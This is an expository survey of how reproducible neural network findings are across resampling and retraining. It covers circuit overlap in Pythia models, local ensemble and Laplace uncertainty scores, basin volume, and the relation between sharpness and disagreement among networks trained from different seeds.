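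A harder test is to find the circuits again on different images of the same classes, such as unusual or blurred photographs. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones in this test too, although both varied a lot on one of the four image collections. Repeating the search added little computing time because the researchers could store and reuse each image's scores. A thousand searches took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single search.

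### Different edges, same behavior

Low edge overlap between circuits would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The model reads a series of random tokens, later sees the start of the series again, and has to produce the token that came next the first time. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three datasets for each condition and used them to find 75 circuits across five Pythia models. Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount.

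The table compares the overlap between circuits with how well they worked on tokens from other bands:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of rare-token circuits on common tokens | Accuracy of common-token circuits on rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
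| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands, so most of the variation came from the search and the particular dataset. Pythia-70M had the most consistent edges but was bad at the task even with all its edges intact. In the four larger models, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

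To test whether edges found in only one band did something specific to that band, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all conditions shared. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band the edges came from. Only 1–2% of these edges reappeared in all three searches on their own band. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

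The match in behavior is not perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common tokens were right on only 71.7% of rare-token prompts, which the researchers attribute to those circuits having fewer edges. However, their test was stricter than in many studies, which keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. That looser method raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points here and would have made almost any two circuits look equivalent.

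The circuits in *CircuitSteer* are of a different kind, linking SAE features in different layers. The steering vectors built from them stayed similar when the edges changed. Each vector is an average over many features, so swapping a few edges has little effect on it. The vectors' effect on behavior also held across the two draws of prompts. They reduced toxic output by an average of 0.175 (standard deviation 0.011) and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user believes, by 0.073 (standard deviation 0.003).

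The method compares prompts that show the behavior with prompts that do not, and its results also depend on the choice of the second group. Replacing only that group with another sample of the same type gave an edge overlap of 0.20 on sycophancy and reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014. Replacing it with ordinary web text or Wikipedia articles gave zero overlap and eliminated the effect.

Low overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes two circuits that clearly were not interchangeable, with an overlap of 0.46, about the same as in Pythia-410M. Both were tested on one version of a task about keeping track of which items belong together. The circuit found on that version recovered 93% of the performance of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the circuit found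 on another version recovered only 39%, a much larger drop than bootstrap noise could explain. An auditor would have to test circuits on each other's prompts to tell whether they are interchangeable despite low overlap.

### Why a stable circuit may not replicate

All these experiments vary the prompts or the search and keep the model fixed. A retrained model adds another source of variation. Let $\hat\mu_e$ be the average score of edge $e$, $D$ the set of prompts and $\theta$ the trained weights. If the edge has an identifiable counterpart in every model, the total variance of its score splits into two parts:

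$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_e) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}_D(\hat\mu_e \mid \theta)\big] + \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\mu_e \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first term is the variation from the choice of prompts within a model, averaged over models, and the second is the variation between models. A bootstrap on one model estimates the first term for that model but provides no information about the second. Using more prompts shrinks the first term toward zero without changing the second. A circuit that changes under resampling is therefore poorly measured, but one that stays the same may still be specific to that model.

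There is evidence that the second term can be large. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) covers ten Pythia-160M models that differ only in their training seed. All ten are 91–99% accurate on IOI, but the number of attention heads needed to carry the answer on at least 90% of prompts varies. Two of the models need one head, four need two, and three need three. For the tenth model, the search turned up no sufficient set smaller than five.

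The models also differ in how much one head can do alone. In one of them, the most effective head is enough by itself on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the figure is only 23.6%. With 1,000 pairs of prompts, the standard errors of these percentages are about 0.2 and 1.3 points. Bootstrapping the prompts in either model would give almost the same percentage every time, even though the models differ by 76 points.

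McCann found a similar contrast in tiny transformers trained on bracket sequences. Estimates of each component's importance had a correlation above 0.999 with the effects measured in the same network, which the estimation method guarantees mathematically. The same estimates had a correlation of only 0.52–0.69 with the effects measured in retrained networks, even after McCann aligned the networks' weights.

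Comparing circuits across models also requires a different matching rule. Within one model, "head 9 in layer 9" always refers to the same component, but in a retrained model the head with that label may do something else. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), models trained with three seeds all developed heads that copy repeated text, but none were in the same positions. A Jaccard index on labeled edges would be close to zero for such models, even if their circuits worked the same way.

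No published study appears to have tested whether circuits stable under bootstrap resampling are more likely to reappear in retrained models. One obstacle is that few language models come with several training seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) names the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as options for this kind of work. Terminology may be another obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines "cross-seed agreement" as the average similarity of results when researchers "train or apply" a method with different seeds, so a high score could come from either training the method again or applying it again.

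Edges that are stable under resampling may also be more likely to replicate across training runs, because an edge with a large effect on nearly every prompt is probably doing something the task requires, which other models need to do too. But if the task has several equally good solutions, an edge could be stable under resampling in one model and absent from others. Researchers could test the connection directly on the ten Pythia-160M models by bootstrapping the circuit in each one, matching heads by what they do, and computing how well an edge's inclusion frequency in one model predicts whether it has a counterpart in the others.

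Until someone runs that test, bootstrap results are more useful for interpreting a comparison between models than for replacing it. On IOI, pairs of bootstrap circuits from the same Llama-3.2-1B model had an average overlap of 0.39. If circuits from two retrained models also had an overlap of 0.39 after matching, that would be no evidence that the circuits differ, because resampling the data for a single model produces just as much variation.

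## Flat directions of the loss and predictions that vary between runs

Two networks with similar accuracy can give different answers for the same input, as Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry classifiers did. An auditor with only one network would like to know which of its answers would change if it were retrained with a new seed. One approach is to find changes to the weights that leave the training loss almost the same, and check whether they change the answer.

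### What the training data leave open

Think of a network's $p$ weights as a single point $\theta$ in $p$-dimensional space. At the end of training the loss has almost no slope, so a small step $\Delta$ away from the trained weights $\theta^*$ changes it by

$$L(\theta^* + \Delta) - L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors $\xi_j$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step of length $c$ along $\xi_j$ changes the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_j c^2$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in a steep direction of curvature 10, but by only 0.000005 in a flat direction of curvature 0.001.

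Large networks have many flat directions because they have more weights than the data can determine. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, point out that in a common approximation to the Hessian, the number of directions with any curvature is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Under this approximation, a network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 10,000 examples, has at least 900,000 flat directions. The number of clearly steep directions is usually much smaller. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, cite evidence that it is roughly the number of classes minus one.

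Flat directions of the loss matter for a particular input only if the network's output on that input changes along them. Whether a prediction varies between runs is therefore a different question from how flat the solution is overall.

### The local ensemble score

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) turns this idea into a score for each input. The score measures how much predictions would differ across many copies of a trained network, each moved a small random distance along the flat directions. All the copies fit the training data about equally well, so if they disagree about a new input, the data did not determine the answer.

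Nobody has to build these copies, because the gradient $g(x)$ shows how the prediction $\hat y$ for input $x$ responds to small changes in the weights:

$$\hat y(x, \theta^* + \Delta) \approx \hat y(x, \theta^*) + g(x)^\top \Delta$$

Sort the eigenvectors from steepest to flattest, treat the first $m$ as steep, and let the columns of $U_m$ be the rest. If the random step has variance $\epsilon$ in every flat direction and none in the steep ones, its covariance is $\epsilon\, U_m U_m^\top$. The variance of the prediction is then

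$$\text{Var}\big(g^\top \Delta\big) = \epsilon\, g^\top U_m U_m^\top g = \epsilon\, \|U_m^\top g\|^2$$

The local ensemble score $\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \|U_m^\top g(x)\|$ is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions. The standard deviation of the copies' predictions is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times this score.

A model with two weights shows how this works. It predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its training loss is half the squared error, summed over two examples: input (1, 1) with label 2, and input (2, 2) with label 4. Any weights that add up to 2 fit both perfectly. The Hessian has an eigenvalue of 10 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). Suppose one run ends at weights (1, 1) and another at (3, −1):

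| New input | Prediction, run 1 | Prediction, run 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 1.41 |

The gap between the runs is exactly proportional to the score. The loss has no slope along (1, −1), so gradient descent never moves these weights in that direction, and each run keeps the random value it started with there. In a real network the prediction is not linear in the weights, and another seed may end up far away, where the flat directions are different.

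### Finding the steep directions

For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration, which only requires the product of the Hessian and a vector. The method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian repeatedly, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After about $m$ steps it gives good estimates of the $m$ steepest directions. The score is the length of the gradient after subtracting its components along those directions. The auditor finds the directions once and can reuse them for every new input.

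There is no established rule for choosing $m$. If $m$ is too small, some steep directions remain and the score is too high. If it is too large, the method also removes flat directions, and the score misses some of the variation. On a toy problem, Madras and colleagues detected inputs from outside the training range with an AUROC above 0.9 after removing only two directions, though removing ten worked best for that network. They knew which inputs were outside the range, but an auditor choosing $m$ would not.

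Memory is the main obstacle to using the method on large models, because storing $m$ directions takes $m \times p$ numbers. In one experiment, Madras and colleagues used 3,000 directions for an image classifier with 1.37 million weights, which takes about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For a model with a billion weights, the same number of directions would take 12 terabytes. Miani and colleagues reduce the memory needed by compressing each direction with a random projection that roughly preserves lengths and angles. They applied their version to an image model with 200 million weights.

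### The test against twenty retrained networks

Madras and colleagues tested the score on four small datasets of numerical records. For each, they trained twenty networks that differed only in the seed, and compared the score for each test input with the standard deviation of the twenty predictions. The correlation was 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.50 for diabetes, 0.76 for abalone and 0.87 for wine quality. Predictions for the diabetes data varied about ten times as much as those for the other datasets, which the researchers attribute to noisier data.

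These figures do not measure how well a score from one run would work, because Madras and colleagues averaged each input's score over all twenty networks before computing the correlation. If half the variation in a single network's scores were noise specific to that network, averaging would remove nearly all of that noise. A correlation of 0.76 for the averages would then correspond to about 0.55 for a single network, and 0.50 to about 0.36. The actual drop could be smaller or larger, and one could measure it by computing a separate correlation for each of the twenty networks.

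There is some reason to expect noise of this kind. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence scores were inconsistent between runs that differed only in how the data was shuffled. These scores estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, and they often rely on the Hessian.

The correlations also lack a simple baseline. An input with a large gradient tends to have a high score whichever directions the method removes, so the length of the whole gradient might have predicted the spread nearly as well.

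### Weighting directions by their curvature

The Laplace approximation is an older way to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction from the Hessian. It treats the loss as defining a probability distribution over weights, and replaces that distribution with a bell curve centered on the trained network. The variance of a prediction is then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{Laplace}}(x) \approx g^\top H^{-1} g = \sum_j \frac{(\xi_j^\top g)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

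Every direction $\xi_j$ contributes here, scaled by one over its curvature $\lambda_j$. One justification is that if the loss may rise by at most $\delta$, the model's weights can move a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta/\lambda_j}$ along $\xi_j$, which is farther in flatter directions. *ElliCE* (2026) uses this reasoning to find the largest change in a prediction for a given rise in the loss. Local ensembles instead allow steps of the same typical size in every flat direction.

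Inverse weighting is unreliable when the curvature is close to zero. Curvatures of 0.01 and 0.0001 are both flat for practical purposes, but their weights are 100 and 10,000, and a curvature of exactly zero makes the variance infinite. Small errors in the flattest eigenvalues can therefore dominate the result. Researchers usually use damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but the result then depends on the constant.

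Another method, Resampling Uncertainty Estimation, approximates retraining the network on bootstrap samples of its data. Dawid and colleagues applied both this method and local ensembles to a network that identifies phases of matter. Resampling Uncertainty Estimation uses the inverse Hessian to estimate how far the weights would move if some training examples counted more and others less. This estimate also becomes unreliable when directions are very flat, and it measures sensitivity to the data instead of the seed. In the two-weight example, the network already fits both training examples perfectly, so resampling them would not move the trained weights. The estimated variance would be zero for every input, including the one on which the two runs differ by 4.

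For very wide networks, there is a theory of how Laplace variance relates to the spread across seeds. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, study networks whose weights barely move during training, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from their initial values. Under a simplifying assumption about the initial predictions, the Laplace variance is always at least as large as the approximate variance across random initializations. The reason is clearer one direction at a time. If a completely flat direction has a weight of 1, their formulas give a direction with curvature $\lambda$ these weights:

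$$\text{Laplace: } \frac{\beta}{\lambda + \beta} \qquad\qquad \text{spread across seeds: } \left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda + \beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a local ensemble that treats curvatures of 1 or more as steep, the weights compare as follows:

| Curvature | Laplace | Spread across seeds | Local ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1 |
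| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training removes more of the seed's effect in steep directions than the Laplace formula implies, but less than a sharp cut-off, which treats all of it as removed. Both methods should therefore rank inputs reasonably well for networks the theory covers. It does not cover networks whose weights move far during training.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses a method of this type but perturbs the weights only in the steepest directions, instead of concentrating on the flat ones. In the two-weight example, this would give the most uncertainty to the input (3, 3), on which all runs agree, and none to (1, −1).

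### Evidence from larger networks

Most tests on larger networks measure whether a score is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, not whether it predicts disagreement between retrained networks. Madras and colleagues trained a network to label faces as male or not, using photographs in which all the men and nobody else wore glasses. The network was wrong on 98% of photographs that broke this pattern, so it had evidently learned to detect glasses. If networks trained from other seeds also had error rates of 98%, any two would agree on at least 96% of those photographs, because there are only two labels. A score that predicts disagreement between seeds should then be low for most of these photographs, even though they are unfamiliar.

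Results from this kind of test can still show whether a curvature score behaves like a real ensemble. Miani and colleagues compared several scores with a deep ensemble, allowing each method to store about three times as many numbers as the network has weights. The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Local ensemble | Compressed version | Deep ensemble |
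|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Objects and animals | House numbers | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Food | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the first two rows, the retrained networks nearly always disagreed more about the unfamiliar images, but the local ensemble usually gave those images lower scores. Its scores therefore could not have been tracking disagreement between seeds across the two sets of images. The fourth row shows a mismatch in the other direction. The limited memory is only part of the explanation, since the compressed version can remove many more directions and did no better on clothing.

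Laplace variance and local ensembles had the same AUROC, to two decimal places, on every network except the largest. With so little memory, both methods can identify only a few steep directions. Damping gives all other directions equal weight in the Laplace formula, so the Laplace variance becomes almost the same as the local ensemble score.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared a Laplace approximation, which needs only one training run, with retraining on a robot-control model with 550 million weights. Even when restricted to the last layer, the approximation took about five hours per checkpoint, longer than training a second network. Disagreement between two trained networks was also a much better predictor of how often the robot would succeed at a task.

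For language models, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, drop the Hessian and use the squared length of the gradient. This ranks inputs as a local ensemble with $m = 0$ does. They argue that in large models most eigenvalues are so close to zero that the damping is much larger, which gives most directions nearly equal weight. Also, the training data of most language models is not public, and a Hessian computed from other text can be misleading. In their test on a classifier of newsgroup posts, the plain gradient ranked inputs almost as the full Hessian did (a rank correlation of 0.979). Hessians computed from posts on a single group of topics matched the full Hessian's ranking slightly less closely (0.920–0.962).

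The gradient score was barely better than chance at predicting whether four language models' answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions. This is weak evidence about replication, because a model can make the same factual error after every retraining. On small artificial problems, Grünefeld and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.44–0.99 between the score and a more exact estimate of uncertainty, but they obtained that estimate by sampling weights from a probability distribution rather than by retraining.

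Nobody appears to have compared a curvature score from one language model with the disagreement among copies retrained from new seeds. The Pythia copies with different seeds would suit this test because their training data is public, which removes one objection to computing a Hessian. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives reason to expect a modest result. The researchers trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. The more training the models shared, the less they disagreed. The fitted trend predicts that sharing the first half would remove about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent runs. Small steps around one finished model may therefore miss much of what a new seed would change.

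## Flat minima and basin volume as signs of reproducibility

Flatness can describe a whole network as well as its answer to one input. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it quickly. The region of low loss around a minimum is often called its basin, and flatter minima have larger basins. If the chance of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's size, a new run should be more likely to find a large basin again, along with any structures that the networks in it share. An auditor could then estimate how reproducible a network is by measuring how flat its minimum is.

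### The volume hypothesis

The idea that training favors large regions of weight space is known as the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions. In the strong version, training draws the final weights $\theta$ from a Bayesian posterior:

$$p(\theta) \propto \rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}$$

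Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the initial weights and $L$ is the loss. Among regions with equally low loss, a region's probability would depend only on the share of the initial distribution it covers. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent pulls weights together much faster along steep directions than along flat ones. The basin version requires only that the chance of ending in each basin be proportional to its size, so the optimizer can still reach some points within a basin more often than others.

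Suppose there are only two basins, A and B, and A is nine times as large as B. A new run ends in A 90% of the time. A feature that exists only in A therefore has a 90% chance of reappearing, and one that exists only in B has a 10% chance. Two independent runs end in the same basin with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

The optimizer may also favor one basin for reasons other than size. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two effects:

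$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} \times \frac{d_A}{d_B}$$

The first ratio compares the volumes of the basins, and the second compares how densely training fills them. If training fills B three times as densely as A, the odds of landing in A fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The feature in A then reappears 75% of the time, and two runs land in the same basin 62.5% of the time.

Small differences in flatness can produce enormous differences in volume. The volume of a bowl-shaped basin is proportional to the product of the distances the weights can move in each direction before the loss rises by $c$. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, that distance is $\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. In a network with a million weights, raising the curvature by 1% in every direction shrinks the basin by a factor of $1.01^{500{,}000}$, or about $10^{2161}$. Real basins are therefore unlikely to have a volume ratio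 as small as nine to one.

Some experiments support the hypothesis on small problems. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with an estimate of what random sampling would find among weights that fit the data. SGD found individual functions about as often as the estimate predicted for random sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) reports a similar pattern for a range of architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the learning rate. The chance that SGD converges on a given function is the probability that the whole function will replicate. But these studies estimated the results of random sampling with an approximation suited to extremely wide networks.

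Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided that approximation by using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how test accuracy is distributed across all the weight settings that fit every training image. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the most common accuracy in their base network was 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank in most of their comparisons as the dataset grew, so volume may explain more of the outcome of training on large datasets. But even with 600 images, gradient descent usually found networks that were far from typical. Equal accuracy also would not show that random sampling and training produce the same features.

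### Measuring the volume around a network

Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate the volume of the region around one trained network. The region includes every point reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without changing the network's predictions too much. They usually limit the change to an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.01 nats.

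The method picks a random direction $u$ in weight space and searches for the distance $r(u)$ at which the predictions cross the limit. After repeating this for many directions, it combines the distances:

$$\text{volume} = \frac{S_n}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights and $S_n$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. For a circle, $n$ is 2 and $S_n$ is $2\pi$, which gives the area $\pi r^2$.

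Scherlis and Belrose then weight the volume by the distribution of initial weights. This turns it into the probability that a network with random weights would already behave like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability as

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. It is about as unlikely as 31 million weights each independently hitting a target with odds of one in several hundred billion.

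Under the basin hypothesis, the probability that training would find the network again is this figure divided by the total volume of all the networks that training could produce. Nobody knows that total. If the basins in the earlier example had probabilities of $9 \times 10^{-1000}$ and $10^{-1000}$, training would still end in A 90% of the time.

The estimate is also far too imprecise for such a comparison. Because the formula raises each distance to the power $n$, rare directions with long distances determine the average, and a random sample almost always misses them. For example, a region with 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the others has $10^{500}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. But in a random direction, the region's edge is almost always about 1.4 away, which gives an estimate of only about $10^{148}$ times the ball's volume.

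For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimizer already collects during training. The improved estimate is still best treated as a lower bound, and they do not know how close it is to the true volume. To tell odds of 9 to 1 from odds of 90 to 1, an auditor would need to know the volume ratio to within one order of magnitude.

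The estimate also covers only one of the places in weight space where an equivalent network could be. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, moves a network to another point in weight space without changing its behavior. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in more than $10^{2567}$ ways. These exact copies are easy to count, but networks that behave almost identically for other reasons are not. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that training could regularly find small minima if they belong to a large class with similar test loss. A network in a small basin could therefore have structures that replicate well.

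Finally, local volume is a single number for the whole network, so it cannot rank the features inside, some of which may exist in every basin and others in only one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as math problems, which would make the number more specific. But their experiments tested whether volume tracks generalization, not replication. For example, an image classifier they trained to do badly on some held-out images had a smaller volume than a normal one.

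A related measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of a basin shrinks as the limit on the loss becomes stricter. If $V(c)$ is the volume in which the loss is within $c$ of its minimum, then for small $c$

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient (here $\lambda$ no longer stands for curvature). It equals half the number of weights if the loss curves upward in every direction, and it is lower if some directions are completely flat. Researchers use it to measure a network's complexity. It does not determine how large a basin is, however. For a single weight $w$, the losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have a coefficient of ½, but the low-loss region of the first is ten times as wide.

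### Sharpness without a change in function

Sharpness is much easier to compute than volume, but the simplest measures depend on how a network scales its weights, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by $w_2$. It is trained on one example, with input 1 and label 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and give the same output for every input. But the largest curvature of the loss at these weights, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss by 0.005 in the first and by 0.5 in the second.

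A measure that can change fifty-fold while the function stays the same is a poor predictor of what will replicate. The problem also arises outside artificial examples. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that differences in scale are common in comparisons of networks trained with different optimizers, and *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) reports that these differences can distort sharpness in ordinary settings.

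Newer measures correct for scale. Adaptive sharpness measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the example, raising both weights by 1% increases the loss by 0.0002 in either network. Another measure, relative flatness, multiplies curvatures by products of the weights. For $w_2$ alone, this gives $1^2 \times 1 = 1$ in the first network and $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$ in the second. Despite the name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

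### Sharper networks that agree more

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared sharpness with agreement between retrained networks. They trained ten networks in each of six conditions, using the same ten seeds each time. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the training examples in the same order.

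The baseline condition used no regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting). The other conditions used one or more of weight decay, data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then trains the network to do well even after that change. The distance it searches is called the radius.

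The researchers measured sharpness in three ways. Two of the measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, correct for scale. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how the loss responds when all the weights grow in proportion. The third measure, SAM sharpness, is the average change in loss after small random steps, and it does not correct for scale. To measure agreement, they used the disagreement rate between networks from the same condition.

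These are the results for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The last column divides disagreement by test error:

| Condition | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | Test error | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.032 | 35 | 28.0% | 28.2% | 1.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.065 | 60 | 27.9% | 28.1% | 1.01 |
| SAM | 0.107 | 75 | 20.6% | 16.8% | 0.82 |
| Weight decay + SAM | 0.127 | 89 | 19.8% | 16.2% | 0.82 |
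| Augmentation | 3.94 | 2,903 | 11.4% | 12.1% | 1.06 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 5.57 | 4,971 | 9.2% | 6.9% | 0.75 |

The sharper the networks were, the more they agreed, which is the exact opposite of what the flatness argument predicts. But the sharper networks also had lower test error, and more accurate networks can disagree on fewer images. Two networks that are each wrong on 9.2% of images can disagree on at most 18.4%. Augmentation made the networks much sharper without lowering the ratio of disagreement to error, so its effect on agreement seems to come from accuracy. SAM did lower the ratio, which suggests that it also makes networks more likely to share their mistakes.

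The pattern was common but not universal. The next table compares the baseline with augmentation plus SAM for every combination of network and dataset, using the main training settings. VGG19 is another image classifier, ViT is a vision transformer, and the last row is a small network with the GPT-2 architecture that learned to identify the country a name comes from:

| Network and data | Fisher–Rao norm | Accuracy | Disagreement |
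|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 5.6 | 72.0% → 90.8% | 28.2% → 6.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.29 → 4.2 | 53.0% → 70.5% | 45.2% → 26.9% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 0.48 → 25.2 | 50.3% → 52.0% | 38.5% → 51.4% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 → 4.3 | 78.2% → 90.3% | 20.4% → 7.5% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.16 → 5.7 | 57.5% → 65.6% | 39.6% → 32.6% |
| VGG19, TinyImageNet | 0.34 → 19.2 | 60.4% → 59.4% | 23.8% → 44.0% |
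| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → 22.4 | 61.0% → 66.8% | 40.8% → 20.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.65 → 19.7 | 30.9% → 52.3% | 72.3% → 44.6% |
| GPT-2, names | 0.04 → 1.8 | 87.6% → 87.1% | 10.9% → 9.4% |

The regularized networks were sharper in all nine cases. They agreed more in seven and much less in the two that used TinyImageNet. Accuracy barely changed on TinyImageNet, so it cannot explain the rise in disagreement. A more likely reason is that the regularized networks had not finished learning. The regularized ResNet18 networks classified only about 69% of their training images correctly, compared with nearly 100% for the baseline. The TinyImageNet networks also started from shared pretrained weights, with only a new final layer set at random, so they differed less at the start of training.

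Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned. In one experiment, small networks had to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. The networks were sharper when the circles were closer together. Every network labeled all the test points correctly, so they all agreed on those points even though their sharpness differed.

Memorization also makes networks sharper. When the researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283. A high norm could therefore come from either a precise boundary that every run learns or memorized noise, and the norm alone is not enough to tell which.

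### Why the trend can reverse

Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each training step). The table shows relative flatness and disagreement for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Baseline: relative flatness | Baseline: disagreement | Augmentation + SAM: relative flatness | Augmentation + SAM: disagreement |
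|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 256 | 34.6 | 28.2% | 4,971 | 6.9% |
| 0.001 | 128 | 27.9 | 22.7% | 7,533 | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 16.6 | 13.8% | 1,173 | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 8.8 | 12.5% | 2,354 | 5.6% |

Flatter networks agreed more among the four baselines, but sharper networks agreed more within each row. Mason-Williams and colleagues connect such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

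The reversal is possible because training choices affect sharpness and agreement separately. Here, a higher learning rate made the baseline networks flatter, while augmentation plus SAM made them sharper, but accuracy and agreement rose in both cases. An auditor comparing the sharpness of two networks would therefore need to know how their training differed before concluding anything about replication.

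The choice of measure can also reverse the trend. In *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained sets of three ResNet18 networks and varied only SAM's radius. Networks with lower adaptive sharpness agreed more with each other, even after the researchers divided disagreement by error. This held on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

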